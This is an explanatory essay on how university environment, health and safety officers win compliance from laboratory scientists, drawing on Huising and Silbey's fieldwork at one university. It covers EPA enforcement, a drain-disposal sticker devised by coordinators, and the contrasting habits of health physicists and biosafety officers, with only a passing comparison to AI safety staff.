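# How university safety officers win compliance from scientists through relationships, and what this suggests for AI safety staff

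## University safety officers, laboratory scientists and the study of Eastern University

University safety officers keep research laboratories within the law on hazardous materials and try to protect the people who work there. In the United States they usually belong to an environment, health and safety (EHS) office, which oversees radioactive sources, germs, toxins and chemicals across the campus. They hold official powers over laboratories, but the scientists in charge rank well above them in the university and often regard safety rules as an interruption.

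Some officers get cooperation anyway. Most of the evidence on how they do it comes from ethnography, in which researchers watch people at work for months or years. Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey did most of this research, at a single American university. AI safety staff, who work for an AI developer to find and reduce the risks of its models, also have to influence colleagues they do not command.

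### What an EHS office does

A single biology laboratory may hold radioisotopes, viruses and flammable solvents, each under its own federal, state and city rules, so EHS offices divide the work by hazard. In *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, Huising and Silbey (2013) studied an office of more than fifty staff at a university they call Eastern University. Its health physicists, who are radiation safety specialists, oversaw radioisotopes, and its biosafety officers oversaw biological materials such as pathogens, toxins and viruses. Industrial hygienists dealt with what workers breathe in or touch, environmental managers with waste and emissions, and general safety staff with problems such as blocked corridors.

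Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, sorted the work of the first two groups into three kinds. Advisory work means getting a laboratory the permissions and equipment it needs, training its members and answering their questions. Maintenance work is humbler and consists of collecting waste, delivering disposal bins, checking instruments, inspecting and keeping records. Response work covers spills and accidents. Everyone in the two groups had at least a bachelor's degree and most had a master's. Professional accreditation in either field takes six years or more of responsible experience.

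Much of what they need to know is local, though, and isn't taught in any degree. *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, is a first-hand account by an officer with 28 years in the job, part of it at the University of New Hampshire. The officer learned which steam pipes fed the laboratory steriliser, and so knew what to shut off when one burst. The officer also learned to change the batteries in the high-containment laboratory's door locks, because the IT staff did not want to go through the background checks for that laboratory.

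### Formal authority and its limits

The specialists at Eastern had a fair amount of formal authority, meaning the official right to give orders. A laboratory needed an internal licence before it could work with radioisotopes or biological materials. The principal investigator (PI) is the scientist, usually a professor, who runs a laboratory and answers for its work. To get a licence, the PI submitted a protocol describing the experiments and precautions. For biological work, the biosafety officers assigned the laboratory a level from 1 to 4 on a federal scale of risk. A university committee then had to approve the protocol. The chief biosafety officer chaired the biohazards committee, and the chief health physicist chaired the radiation committee. Once work began, the specialists inspected it, and after a serious enough lapse the laboratory, or the whole university, could lose the right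 to use the materials.

The law behind such powers is patchy. The biosafety officer in Issues in Science and Technology counts five significant systems of rules that the United States has introduced for biological research since 1976. Only the rules on bloodborne pathogens and on "select agents", a federal list of especially dangerous germs and toxins, carry penalties. The other three are conditions of government funding, and institutions that breach them do not always lose that funding.

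Huising's paper centres on a problem that even a complete set of legal powers would not solve. An order works only when the person who receives it chooses to obey, and the old professions could mostly take that choice for granted. A patient goes to a doctor because something hurts, believes the doctor can help, and can go elsewhere if they fall out. A scientist does not choose a safety officer, and neither can dismiss the other. The officer's advice solves a problem for the university or the state, and may make the scientist's own day longer. The officer is also the more dependent of the two, needing compliant laboratories to prove that their expertise is worth paying for, while the scientist could get through most weeks without the officer.

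Rank makes this worse. *Why do laws need to be practical?* (Silbey, 2019) describes the university as two organisations joined together. Safety officers belong to the administrative side, where authority runs from the top down. PIs belong to the academic side, where professors are nominally at the bottom of the hierarchy but also fill its highest offices, and have great autonomy because the university's reputation and research income come from their work. The biosafety officer quoted above learned in a graduate class that the person who can shut a laboratory in theory often cannot do so in practice, and that tenured professors tend to get more leniency than other staff. As a remedy, the class discussed taking a decision through the biosafety committee so that it did not seem to come from one individual.

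At Eastern, a facilities coordinator in a large research centre gave the committee designing the new safety rules a half-joking account of what happens to a safety complaint. A safety representative raises a problem with the PI, who answers "don't bother me". The representative brings in a colleague from the department, then the department head, and gets the same answer each time. The complaint then goes to a departmental committee, which the coordinator called "all powerful". Huising and Silbey, who recorded the speech, took it as irony because the committee's members are faculty who would also rather not be bothered.

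### The gap and the enforcement pyramid

Even scientists who want to comply run into rules that do not fit their work. Silbey gave MIT News an example. A laboratory must have a designated place for used chemicals, but a researcher in the middle of an experiment at a fume hood, the ventilated cabinet that draws off vapours, may be 50 feet from that place and may finish with one chemical after another. The researcher has to work out whether each one requires a walk across the room, or whether a collecting jar may be kept in the hood, provided that it does not block the vents. People who run experiments settle such questions for themselves every day, with or without a safety officer's advice.

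Scholars of regulation call the difference between what rules prescribe and what people do at work the gap. In *Governing the gap* (2011), Huising and Silbey reported that it reappeared even when a university wrote its own procedures for its own laboratories, with money and goodwill behind the effort. This suggests that legislators' unfamiliarity with laboratories is not the only cause. They argue that no written procedure can foresee everything that happens in daily work. If they are right, better drafting will narrow the gap somewhat but never close it, and safety officers will still have to decide which departures to tolerate, which to correct, and how.

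The theory of responsive regulation, associated with the criminologist John Braithwaite, offers one well-known answer to how regulators can win compliance. It pictures enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator persuades through advice and repeated conversation, and a safety officer's private correction of a scientist at the bench belongs here. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to warnings, then to penalties, and at the tip can close the operation down. Most cases should end at the base, partly because everyone involved knows that the upper layers exist.

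Eastern's own rules on consequences were similar in the end, after hundreds of hours of negotiation among academic leaders, the university's lawyer, safety staff and laboratory people. For a minor incident, the first step was to discuss what had gone wrong and perhaps give a spoken warning. A moderately serious incident could bring a written warning, a review by peers or a halt to the work until the laboratory produced a plan. For the worst cases, penalties extended to limits on buying regulated materials and the loss of a laboratory's authorisation to operate.

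The head of radiation protection told the committee that only three incidents had gone up to the university-wide committee in more than 25 years, though the number is rough because he was speaking from memory in a meeting. Persuasion may have settled nearly everything at the lowest level, as the theory predicts, or people may have been reluctant to confront professors. Huising and Silbey lean towards the second explanation, since they conclude that Eastern's system shielded faculty members from responsibility more than it held them to account.

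### The inspection of 1999 and the new management system

Eastern is a private research university in the eastern United States with more than 500 laboratories ("more than 400" in Silbey's 2019 draft). From the Second World War until 2001, its safety specialists more or less governed themselves. Each group followed the standards of its own profession and sent the university an annual report. A search of Eastern's records found no event, problem or mistake that had disrupted this arrangement in those fifty years. The safety record was good, though Silbey mentions occasional laboratory fires and an eye injured by a laser.

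In the mid-1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned its attention to polluters it had previously left alone, including the armed forces, municipalities and universities. It notified dozens of universities that it would inspect them, and in 1999 inspectors spent five days at Eastern University. They recorded more than 3,000 violations of the federal laws on hazardous waste, clean air and clean water, but the agency and the university both regarded all but one as minor.

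The EPA inspectors objected mainly to Eastern's lack of uniform practices and clear accountability. One laboratory was a model of good practice. Another had uncapped bottles, unlabelled waste and students without safety glasses, yet no recorded accidents or spills. No one could say what policy allowed the two to differ so much, or why nothing had gone wrong in the second. The inspectors also could not trace a line of command from a laboratory bench through the specialist groups to the university's leaders, so they could not establish who was responsible for what. As Silbey puts it, the academic freedom that Eastern's faculty prized looked like mismanagement to the EPA. These objections concerned how Eastern governed its laboratories and left open whether the laboratories were dangerous.

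The two sides negotiated a consent decree, a settlement that a court records and can enforce, and the federal court entered it in June 2001. Eastern admitted no violation. It avoided a fine and bad publicity, and in return promised to build a management system for its laboratories and publish the design so that other universities could copy it. It had five years to do so, although the EPA normally allows a year or less.

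A management system is a formal set of roles, manuals, checklists, training and records through which an organisation regulates itself. Once the procedures are written down, people with general administrative skills are meant to be able to keep the organisation compliant without an expert close by. Eastern's system moved responsibility for compliance from the safety specialists to the scientists and their departments. The specialists would still train researchers, help with licences and advise on unusual hazards, but would otherwise keep their distance from daily laboratory work. Although the EPA's inspection had dealt largely with chemicals, senior administrators extended the system to radiation and biological materials, so health physicists and biosafety officers also faced major changes that their own work had not prompted.

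Eastern created a new post, the EHS coordinator, to make the system work day to day. Each academic department had its own coordinator or shared one with a smaller neighbour. The coordinators were generalists. One had been a technician in a hospital laboratory and had represented it at health and safety meetings; another had a master's degree in environmental studies but no extensive training in radioisotopes or biohazards. Their job was to inspect laboratories, judge what they found and persuade researchers to fix any problems.

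The specialists gave them a cool reception. They had sat through earlier waves of university reform, and one described the usual policy as "ignore it until it goes away". They attended the design meetings and helped with the manuals and checklists, but the coordinators found the resulting documents close to useless. Department heads took little interest unless there was an accident. One coordinator said, "We are literally flying by the seat of our pants," and added that scientists wanted advice the coordinators could not give. Still, the EPA returned in the seventh year after the decree, found the university compliant and lifted the order.

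### How the researchers studied Eastern, and what the study can show

Silbey, Huising and other ethnographers followed this process from 2001 to 2007. Some sat in the committees that were designing the system, while others worked in laboratories and waited for the changes to reach them. They met every week to compare notes. They interviewed scientists, administrators, safety staff and government officials, collected documents and ran several surveys. Silbey gives the fullest description of the laboratory research, which consisted of participant observation in more than twenty laboratories, across five sciences and in medical and engineering departments, for at least three months each. The team also observed meetings between the university's lawyers and the EPA's, and followed the audits up to the last one.

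Huising shadowed the health physicists and biosafety officers five days a week for four months, collecting waste and delivering supplies alongside them. She then returned several days a month over 22 months. She also conducted 61 formal interviews and recorded 95 informal conversations. She compared the two groups using the 71 laboratories that both oversaw.

Fieldwork on this scale is good at showing how things happen. Scientists can say in a survey whether they follow the waste rules, but an observer who spends three months in the laboratory sees what goes down the sink, hears what people say about the safety officer after the officer leaves, and can trace a query from the bench to the committee and back. The team could also watch a practice develop that its practitioners had no name for, which a questionnaire would have missed.

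The method provides much weaker evidence of how common any of this is. Silbey says that Eastern is an elite and atypical institution, and that she treats it as an outlier for building theory rather than a sample for testing it. Its administrators also believed in the project and funded it generously, so an approach that worked there might fail, or matter more, at a university with a tenth of the money. The papers share one site and largely one body of fieldwork, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among studies of separate universities would be.

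Cause is harder still to establish. Huising compared two groups of specialists, which is far better than studying one, but the groups differed in many ways at once. She tried to rule out the obvious alternative explanations, such as different clients, qualifications or legal duties. She noticed the contrast in complaints only after the fact and then went back to her notes to explain it. This is normal in this kind of research, but it means that nobody has tested her explanation on new cases. The outcomes studied are compliance, cooperation and complaints. Eastern had few serious accidents before the reform, so accident figures had little room to improve, and none of these papers shows that any way of working made people safer.

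### Relational regulation and relational authority

Two findings from Eastern have confusingly similar names, and it is easy to run them together as a general lesson that relationships matter.

The coordinators practised what Huising and Silbey call relational regulation, which means keeping practice close to the rules by understanding and using the connections among people, offices and buildings, without expecting perfect conformity. When nobody could interpret a rule for them, the coordinators compared notes, asked anyone who might know, pieced together the conflicting answers and settled on a workable standard. Relational regulation has little to do with warmth, and Huising and Silbey distinguish it from research on emotional bonds and mutual respect at work. For example, a coordinator could practise it by finding out how two buildings' pipes connect.

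The health physicists had relational authority, the capacity to get people to comply voluntarily, which is built through dealings with them in which personal ties matter a good deal. Huising traces it to the health physicists' habit of doing their own menial work in the laboratories, which the biosafety officers handed to others. The health physicists were established experts, backed by licences and inspections, but they had to earn the scientists' willing consent one laboratory at a time. The coordinators began with neither specialist knowledge nor an established place in the university, and first had to find out what to tell a scientist who asked.

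The evidence for relational regulation is a detailed record of how coordinators resolved particular questions, together with the EPA's verdict that the university had become compliant. The evidence for relational authority is that scientists repeatedly complained to managers about the biosafety officers but never about the health physicists.

The two groups were not allies either. Health physicists and biosafety officers complied with the reform only superficially and refused to write down what they knew, because written procedures would have let others take over their work. Their refusal helped keep the health physicists in the laboratories, but it also left the coordinators with manuals they could not use and scientists waiting for an answer.

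## How safety coordinators turn a vague rule into a usable one

Scientists asked Eastern's new EHS coordinators about bicycles and freezers in corridors and about what a laboratory may pour down its sink. These questions show how the coordinators learned to find answers for themselves.

### What is a clear corridor?

Eastern's city requires that "all exits and main corridors are free of obstruction", and its building inspectors check from time to time. Bicycles, desks, copiers, freezers, centrifuges and shelves with experiments in progress stood along the walls of Eastern's laboratory buildings. Read literally, the rule would prohibit most of this, but another clause softens it by letting an inspector order obstacles removed if he believes they would hinder an evacuation or keep the fire department out. In practice, inspectors often pass corridors that are not completely clear.

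Inspectors' discretion makes sense because a freezer that hardly matters in a fire when it stands against the wall of a wide corridor with exits at both ends might lead to deaths if it stood beside the only staircase. But that discretion doesn't help a coordinator tell a scientist where to put a freezer. One coordinator asked a safety specialist in the central EHS office how many feet had to be clear. "It's a real number," the coordinator insisted. "People call me and ask for it." The specialist had no number to give because he judged each corridor from experience, looking at who used it, what they did there, the building and sometimes even the city block. He could advise on only one corridor at a time.

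This was no help to someone without the experience, though it is hard to fault as an account of how to judge fire risk. The scientists were in a hurry because a city inspector had recently "dumped" a building, emptying it of people until he thought the corridors clear enough. Many of Eastern's laboratories run day and night all year, and an unplanned interruption can destroy an experiment. Scientists who might normally have wanted the safety staff to leave them alone were begging the coordinators to find out what would satisfy the inspectors.

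A department administrator remarked that coordinators lost face with every question they could not answer, and one coordinator thought the worst thing to do in a laboratory was to admit being unsure what the lab needed to do. The official documents were little help. One requirement was "Are chemicals stored appropriately when not in use?", but the documents did not define appropriate storage or specify whether a bottle counts as "not in use" after five minutes or after a few hours. The inspection checklist gave little guidance either.

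Huising and Silbey do not report what clearance, if any, the coordinators settled on for corridors. They use the corridors to show the problem and the sinks to show how coordinators solved one like it.

### Where the four practices come from

In their 2011 paper, *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey traced more than 30 compliance questions through their field notes and interviews. Most were about storing, handling or disposing of hazardous materials, while others included the upkeep of eyewash stations and emergency procedures. For each question, they collected the descriptions given by laboratory members, specialists and coordinators, and recorded who resolved it and how.

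They then went through this material line by line, giving short labels to what people said and did, and ended up with about 40 labels. Next they grouped the labels. For instance, "discussing problem", "meeting" and "sharing experiences" went under the heading "narrating the gap". After doing this for several questions, they compared the groups across other questions and adjusted them until four practices could account for how the questions were resolved: narrating the gap, inquiring without constraint, integrating pluralistic accounts and crafting pragmatic accommodations.

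This is a normal way to analyse field notes, and it keeps the categories close to what people did. Huising and Silbey say that the list may be incomplete and that other practices might serve the same purpose elsewhere. They looked for what resolved questions, and they do not say how many of the thirty-odd questions went through all four practices, or whether coordinators ever used all four without resolving a question. They chose the drain case as an illustration, so it is presumably one of the clearer ones.

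### Narrating the gap

Coordinators told one another what was going on in their laboratories and where the rules did not fit. A few months after they started work, a senior administrator called them together and suggested a weekly meeting. He expected scientists to resist the new system and thought the coordinators might support each other. The meetings would have no agenda, and the coordinators could complain about PIs in confidence. Within half an hour of the first meeting they had begun comparing information instead, and they kept doing so every week for several years, as well as over coffee, by email and in the corridors.

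A researcher brought the coordinators the question of which liquids a laboratory could pour down the drain and which it had to bottle for the hazardous waste contractor. Nobody was sure, and when the coordinators discussed it at a meeting, they found that they had collected conflicting answers. One reported that a biosafety officer, whom the paper calls Joe, had said that laboratories had to sterilise everything to do with animals with bleach. Joe had also said that the blood of certain species could go down the drain but bleach could not, which left it unclear how a laboratory should dispose of blood it had bleached. Another coordinator warned the group not to treat Joe's word as fact, because he knew biosafety but tended to leave out the rules of the EPA, the sewer authorities and the waste regulators.

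A coordinator who had spoken only to Joe would have left with one answer. By comparing several answers, the group could see that no single specialism covered the question. Biosafety officers were responsible for blood, but bleach is a chemical, and sewer rules also cover anything that goes down a sink. Each specialist might be right within one field and still give advice that a laboratory could not follow. Huising and Silbey also stress that problems that had seemed peculiar to one department turned out to be common across the university.

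Talk of this kind does not always serve safety. *Accountability infrastructures*, a 2021 review by Huising and Silbey, describes Rasmussen's research on plant workers who distrusted the official count of slips and falls and drew up an "ugly list" of their own missteps. Over a series of safety meetings organised by managers, the workers' talk gradually came to fit the managers' interests, and together they put on a misleading show of commitment to safety. Eastern's coordinators met without an agenda and mostly without their superiors. They also had to return to a laboratory with an answer they could defend, which probably kept the conversation honest.

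### Inquiring without constraint

For the second practice, the coordinators asked anyone who might know, regardless of job title. They asked the scientists, safety staff at their previous workplaces, unionised facilities workers and even members of their own families.

The coordinators started with blood disposal. A biosafety officer told them that no non-human waste could go down the drain, which conflicts with Joe's advice about certain species. Human blood could be sterilised with bleach, but they did not know how much to use or for how long. One coordinator's spouse told them that a 10% solution was enough. In the laboratories, they saw people leave blood in bleach for anywhere from one to thirty minutes, regardless of the solution's strength. After searching the web and talking again with biosafety and chemical waste specialists, they decided on 20 minutes.

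The coordinators still had to settle whether bleach could go down the drain. They had learned in a university training course that, strictly speaking, not even coffee should, because it is acidic, so it seemed odd to allow bleach. The fluids laboratories wanted to discard were also often mixtures of formaldehyde and blood. One coordinator said that a liquid was acceptable as long as its pH, the measure of how acidic or alkaline it is, was between 5 and 10. Another asked for the pH of a 10% bleach solution. A third had never thought of that as a concern and did not know, but offered to find out.

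Huising and Silbey present this openness as a strength, and it clearly helped the coordinators find out what was going on. It is a weaker basis for deciding how long blood should sit in bleach. They mention no test or published standard behind the 20 minutes, only the round of consultations. But the figure is at least towards the cautious end of what the coordinators had observed, and specialists had a chance to object to it.

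A coordinator then noticed that many of the fume hoods meant for biological work had their own small sinks, and scientists appeared to be pouring chemical waste into them. When the coordinators asked about this, the scientists said that a treatment system purified the liquid before it reached the main drains. One coordinator described this as a belief in "alchemy in the basement". The coordinators had never heard of treatment tanks. They wondered why nobody had mentioned them during the discussions about blood, and how the sinks fitted with the EPA's requirement to collect chemical waste in labelled containers at designated places.

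The specialists were reluctant to explain the plumbing, which they said was outside their expertise. Yet Huising and Silbey also report that the specialists had information about the drains in every building and quietly took it into account when they told individual laboratories what they could pour away. Perhaps the specialists knew which buildings had treatment but not how the pipes ran, or perhaps they did not want to help newcomers take over their work. The coordinators looked for the information elsewhere. One was on good terms with someone in the facilities department and began using that contact to find out where the waste flowed, where the tanks were and how much they could treat.

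### Integrating pluralistic accounts

By now the coordinators had many reports that contradicted one another. The third practice was to look for an explanation that fit them all, instead of deciding whom to believe. They compared what scientists, facilities managers and some of the specialists had told them with the building blueprints, and found that the belief in a treatment plant had two sources.

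Years earlier, one building had a treatment plant for its wastewater, so specialists let its laboratories pour acids and other hazardous liquids down the drain, though laboratories elsewhere had to bottle them. The specialists did not explain that the permission depended on the building, and scientists who moved to laboratories without such a plant kept pouring the liquids away.

The second source dated from the 1960s, when Eastern built several buildings with basement tanks of limestone chips, which neutralise acid, and piped drainage from some older buildings into the tanks. Over the next forty years, renovations disconnected some of those older buildings. Builders removed some tanks to free basement space and left others. Some floors of some renovated buildings also had five-gallon tanks under individual sinks. Two sinks in similar laboratories could therefore drain to different places,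 and nobody could tell from the bench.

Older scientists who remembered these systems described them to the younger ones they trained. Because the laboratories looked much alike, people assumed that the pipes were alike too, and a practice that had been legal in one building spread to many where it was not. The surviving tanks were also less useful than people imagined. They could neutralise acids, but biological material might interfere with them. They also needed permits, and nobody could say whether anyone had established the legal status of tanks that were by then 45 years old.

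The history also explained why the specialists had seemed to contradict each other, since much of their advice had been about particular buildings. Scientists could end up breaking the law with little carelessness on anyone's part. A specialist gave correct advice, a scientist followed it, and some years later, after an office move, following the same advice was illegal. An inspector who simply cited the offenders would have punished some of them for following the advice they had been given.

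Safety officers who rely on trust run a risk. Scientists followed the specialists' tailored, expert advice, but only the specialists knew the reasons for it, so nobody else could tell when it no longer applied.

### The sticker above the sink

The fourth practice, crafting a pragmatic accommodation, means agreeing on a workable standard that satisfies the purpose of a rule without matching it exactly. The coordinators first reviewed the specialists' advice and separated what the law required from what reflected the specialists' own preferences and caution. They concluded that the plumbing was too complicated and unreliable to build rules on. They wanted one message for the whole campus, with reasons they could give scientists, and the freedom to vary it for a particular laboratory, such as one whose hoods actually drained to a treatment tank. They then lobbied the EHS office and the administrators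 to adopt this approach.

The result was an 8-by-11-inch sticker that went up above laboratory sinks across the university. It lists 11 categories of substance that may go down the drain, and laboratories must bottle every other liquid for a waste company to collect. Huising and Silbey do not reproduce the categories, but the list's design matters more than its contents. Because it names what is permitted, researchers bottle an unfamiliar liquid by default and need not know anything about the basement. A list of forbidden liquids would have let them pour away anything its writers had not thought of.

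The specialists argued hard against it. They said no single rule could suit every laboratory, so a standard document would always misstate the regulations somewhere and fall short of the highest standard of compliance. They also objected that the list was too conservative. Laboratories would bottle liquids they could lawfully pour away, and the university would collect more waste than it would with a list customised to each laboratory.

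The coordinators conceded that no document could capture what every laboratory did, but said the sticker was the best solution for the moment. They would accept some unnecessary bottling in return for more laboratories reaching a decent minimum.

Huising and Silbey side openly with the coordinators and accuse the specialists of letting the perfect get in the way of the good. Their argument is stronger on the first objection. Decades of case-by-case advice had caused the trouble. Such advice works while the adviser is nearby and the scientist stays put, but scientists at Eastern moved. A rule that is the same in every building still applies after they move. The sticker also tends to err on the side of caution, provided that the 11 categories are acceptable at the worst-connected sink on campus, which is presumably why the list was kept short.

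The second objection is stronger than the paper allows. Extra waste has to be stored, carried and paid for, and bottles left in a laboratory are a hazard. A researcher who knows that a forbidden liquid is harmless may also learn to ignore the sticker, and then ignore it for more harmful liquids. Huising and Silbey give no figures for the extra waste, so the expense and risk added by the higher minimum are unknown. They give no figures for pouring either. The case shows in detail how the coordinators arrived at a rule, but not how many people obeyed it.

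In a note, Huising and Silbey connect the quarrel to an old debate about drafting laws. General wording lets the people who apply a law adapt it, though they may do so badly. Readers take a detailed list as complete, which makes sensible additions difficult. Eastern's coordinators chose a list and meant to stay flexible by using their own discretion in applying it. The paper doesn't describe any later exception for a laboratory or any revision of the sticker, although Huising and Silbey predict that new materials would make a revision necessary.

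This is in some tension with the later review, in which Huising and Silbey criticise organisations for treating every internal difference as a failure and trying to eliminate it. They cite Silbey's finding that compliance at Eastern improved when managers deferred to the different histories and working habits of the biology and chemistry departments, whereas the sticker replaced many local answers with one. The two positions are compatible if what matters is whether scientists can see the differences themselves. A chemist knows that chemistry is done differently from biology, but could not have known which basement tank somebody had disconnected in a renovation.

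Huising and Silbey's review of published studies of compliance inside organisations also gives some idea of how common these practices are beyond Eastern. They found plenty of evidence that people work out what to do by talking it over, but much less evidence of organisations openly accepting different solutions in different units, or trying out a solution and revising it. Staff may do these things and keep quiet about them, because regulators and senior managers generally want a single, stable account.

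### What "close to compliant" means

Huising and Silbey call the coordinators' standard "close to compliant". Practice does not match the rule at every moment, but it stays within limits that the coordinators keep trying to narrow. Some laboratory will always have a poorly labelled jar. The coordinators aim to keep such lapses small and brief, and to make sure somebody notices them.

The sticker is evidence that this is not just leniency, because it was stricter than necessary in a building with a working treatment tank. In the corridor case, the city's own rule already allowed a range of obstruction, because it left the inspector to decide how much was too much.

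The phrase does not settle how wide the band may be. A coordinator might tolerate a collecting jar in a fume hood for the pragmatic reason that it does not block the vents, or because she is afraid of the professor. A visitor to the laboratory could not tell which by looking at the jar. Huising and Silbey accept in their review that people negotiate what counts as compliance. Somebody therefore has to be able to say that a practice has drifted too far, and it probably shouldn't be only the person who has to get on with the scientist next week.

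Silbey made a similar point in MIT News' *Anthropologist Silbey receives award for research on forging safety in science labs*, saying that the best results come when pragmatic staff work alongside stricter colleagues who pose a "credible threat". Her example was a study of microfinance in Mexico by her former student Rodrigo Canales. Branches got the best repayment when they had both loan officers who followed the spirit of the rules and officers who were sticklers. Lending is very different from handling laboratory waste, and repayment is much easier to measure than safety, so this is suggestive at most. Huising and Silbey's paper lists outside inspection, free time and light supervision among the conditions that relational regulation needs.

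### What the lifting of the consent decree proves

The EPA was the outside inspector that mattered most at Eastern. When it declared the university compliant and lifted the consent decree, it acknowledged that Eastern still did not apply some regulations perfectly all of the time. The agency was convinced because the university now had a way to learn about lapses and respond to them. Huising and Silbey take this as confirmation that close to compliant was good enough, and they are right in the sense that the regulator accepted it.

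The verdict is also a fair answer to the 1999 complaint, since after the reform someone could say who was responsible for what. The agency had no obvious reason to be lenient with Eastern, except that it had committed itself to the idea that a university could design its own system and probably would not have wanted to announce a failure.

The verdict is much weaker evidence of what went on at the sinks. Huising and Silbey explain in their review that auditors of this kind of system mostly assess whether an organisation has working arrangements for getting things right, and spend less effort checking whether things are right. The audit that was to certify compliance with the decree followed this pattern. *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, also by Huising and Silbey, reports that the audit found full compliance in the form of a well-designed system, but also revealed that many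 of the faculty and some administrators did not know the system well. This counted for less because the university could now identify which professors were ignorant of the system and do something about them. Surveys of faculty, students and staff, both during the design and afterwards, also found that familiarity with the system varied widely.

Before the official audit, the EHS staff held a practice one and deliberately put forward known "bad actors" for interview. They wanted to see how badly these people would do, and they hoped to make them less likely to turn up in the official sample. Huising and Silbey call this an attempt to game the audit and do not say whether it worked. Not everyone on the staff wanted a glowing report. The head of radiation protection hoped for a good result, but not one so good that people would stop changing. He said some of his colleagues wanted the same result,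 but only to protect their resources, since a poor result meant more resources.

Even a flawless audit would not have shown what made Eastern compliant. Huising and Silbey credit the coordinators' grasp of how people, offices and buildings were connected more than the management system itself, but the auditors certified the system. The years of reform had also brought money, compulsory training, twice-yearly inspections and a register of every laboratory's hazards, and any of these might have been enough to satisfy the agency. Separating these explanations would require a second university with the same manuals but no such group of coordinators. The closest comparison in the study is with the handful of Eastern coordinators who never joined in with the others. Some of them left within months, but they are too few to settle the question, and they may have been unsuited to the job in other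 ways.

The case for the coordinators therefore rests on the fieldwork, which follows single questions, such as the one about the drain, from a researcher's query to the sticker on the wall. Senior administrators singled out the most active coordinators as technically strong, creative and personable, but missed how much those coordinators had learned from the group.

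## How menial work and favours win a safety officer cooperation

Eastern's coordinators had to find out what the rules required before they could persuade anyone to follow them. The university's health physicists and biosafety officers already knew the rules, but scientists still treated much of their advice as a nuisance. Huising compared how the health physicists and the biosafety officers dealt with this and attributed the difference largely to who collected the waste.

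### Two groups with the same laboratories

The comparison works because the groups had the same mandate and similar credentials, and because Huising drew her data only from the 71 laboratories that dealt with both, so neither group had an easier set of scientists. Most of these laboratories were in biology, bioengineering, cancer research or neuroscience.

She had not planned the study around this contrast. She noticed the systematic differences only when she sorted the notes and interviews from her two years of fieldwork into categories, and she checked the result with one member of each group and two coordinators. She formally interviewed only specialists, coordinators and directors, so her evidence of what scientists thought comes mainly from what she saw and heard in the laboratories, or from the officers themselves.

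Eastern's health physics and biosafety groups had divided up their work differently from the start, following their founders' preferences. The university set up the health physics group in 1949 and the biosafety group in 1977, when each had only a handful of laboratories to look after. Both kept their founders' habits as the number of laboratories grew to well over 100 using radioisotopes and well over 200 using biological materials. The university was willing to fund both approaches, and its staff took the difference for granted. The same two professions split the work in various ways at other universities, so neither the law nor the hazards determined Eastern's arrangement.

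### Who collects the waste

Both groups reviewed planned experiments, helped laboratories get licences and trained researchers. The biosafety officers did little else apart from an annual inspection. They hired a contractor to collect needles, broken glass and solid waste, and hired one case by case to clean up after accidents. The facilities department maintained the eyewash stations. Laboratories bought their own bins, bags and signs, sterilised their own waste and put it out for collection. When the biosafety officers visited, they arranged it beforehand and dealt almost entirely with one designated person.

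The health physicists described their approach as "soup to nuts". They delivered the radioisotopes, supplied the disposal containers, took away the waste, calibrated the Geiger counters and cleaned up after accidents. At least once every two weeks they turned up unannounced, checked the laboratory for contamination with a Geiger counter, and took wipe samples from the floors and sinks for analysis.

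Huising calls the humbler part of this work "scut work", a hospital term for jobs such as moving patients and adjusting toilet seats. She uses it for menial work that displays no expertise but brings the professional into contact with the people served. Dirty work is a wider category that includes surgery, which takes too much skill to be scut work. A street cleaner's tasks would be scut work for an urban planner only if they could teach the planner something useful.

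Health physicists could enter a laboratory to deliver a container without seeming suspicious of the scientists, whereas a biosafety officer who dropped in unannounced would probably have seemed to be starting an investigation. But the health physicists also checked for contamination with Geiger counters on these fortnightly visits, so the study cannot separate the effect of their help from the effect of the checks.

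### Knowing one laboratory from another

A health physicist with 40 years at Eastern told Huising that laboratories have a rhythm and a mood, which don't appear on a licence application. When the people in a laboratory look tense, they may be about to publish or close to a discovery, and that is when they make mistakes. The health physicist visited such laboratories more often and looked more closely.

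The group shared these observations in conversation and built up unwritten knowledge of each laboratory. One of them might say, "Schwartz's lab is a hot lab." They knew which laboratories had a standing order for waste collection and whose staff would ring up and expect someone at once. They knew which researchers were new, which had slept through the training session, which would respond to teasing in front of their colleagues, and which needed a threat. The health physicists still had formal authority alongside the friendly visits, but they could choose when to use it.

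The biosafety officers also worked to learn about laboratories, but they did it by reading. They studied research protocols, followed each group's web page and kept up with journals such as Cell and the Lancet. Before reviewing a protocol that involved a new vector, an organism that carries pathogens from one host to another, one officer read the recent papers on it. This would have prepared her well to discuss the science. But because protocols describe planned experiments and papers describe ones that worked, she would not have learned from either that a post-doc had been repeating the same step around the clock for weeks.

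Some of the gaps in the officers' knowledge were basic. Researchers eat and drink in laboratories although it is forbidden, keeping coffee cups in drawers and water bottles behind the books. Yet one biosafety officer was surprised by a six-pack of beer in a laboratory fridge during the holidays. A new graduate student asked another officer where to put a needle contaminated with both blood and radioisotopes. The officer asked several clarifying questions and then gave the wrong answer. Waste that falls under two specialisms is an everyday problem in laboratories, as the coordinators had found with bleach and blood.

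One junior biosafety officer had found several new laboratories working with pathogens because the contractors sometimes came across bins of biological sharps outside laboratories that had never produced any before, and told him. When he suggested that collecting sharps might help his group improve compliance, a senior colleague objected that laboratories were already required to register. They were, but the group had not found these laboratories through registration. His example also suggests that a group can delegate the work and still get some of the information if the contractor passes it on, though a contractor who picks up a box in the corridor learns only that the box is there.

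The biosafety officer who wrote in Issues in Science and Technology ran into the same weakness in paperwork. A researcher left part of a plague project off the registration forms, and the review committee found out only by asking questions. Unlike the officers at Eastern, this officer had spent countless hours learning how the high-containment laboratory connected to the rest of the building. When a drain elsewhere clogged, the officer could trace the blockage to the laboratory's steriliser, where somebody had probably melted a plastic container. So biosafety as a profession doesn't rule out hands-on work.

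An officer can also bring some of this knowledge from an earlier job. In *From the Bench to Biosafety*, Ramil describes moving from research into the safety department at an institution where she had worked with many of the scientists. Her former colleagues trusted that anything she asked for would be practical. She had done animal studies, so she could guess which shortcuts researchers would take when in a hurry. The health physicists got a similar understanding by working around other people's experiments.

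### Students and technicians

Eastern's biosafety officers preferred the company of professors. At a crowded training session, one made a great fuss of finding a chair for a young woman standing at the back once he realised she had just joined the faculty. Another ran across a street to greet a famous PI and was almost hit by a car. The officers told Huising that they wanted to relate to researchers as peers, and they opened conversations by asking about the research or discussing recent findings. The researchers did not regard them as peers, but the officers seemed unaware of this, presumably because they were seldom in the labs to hear what people said.

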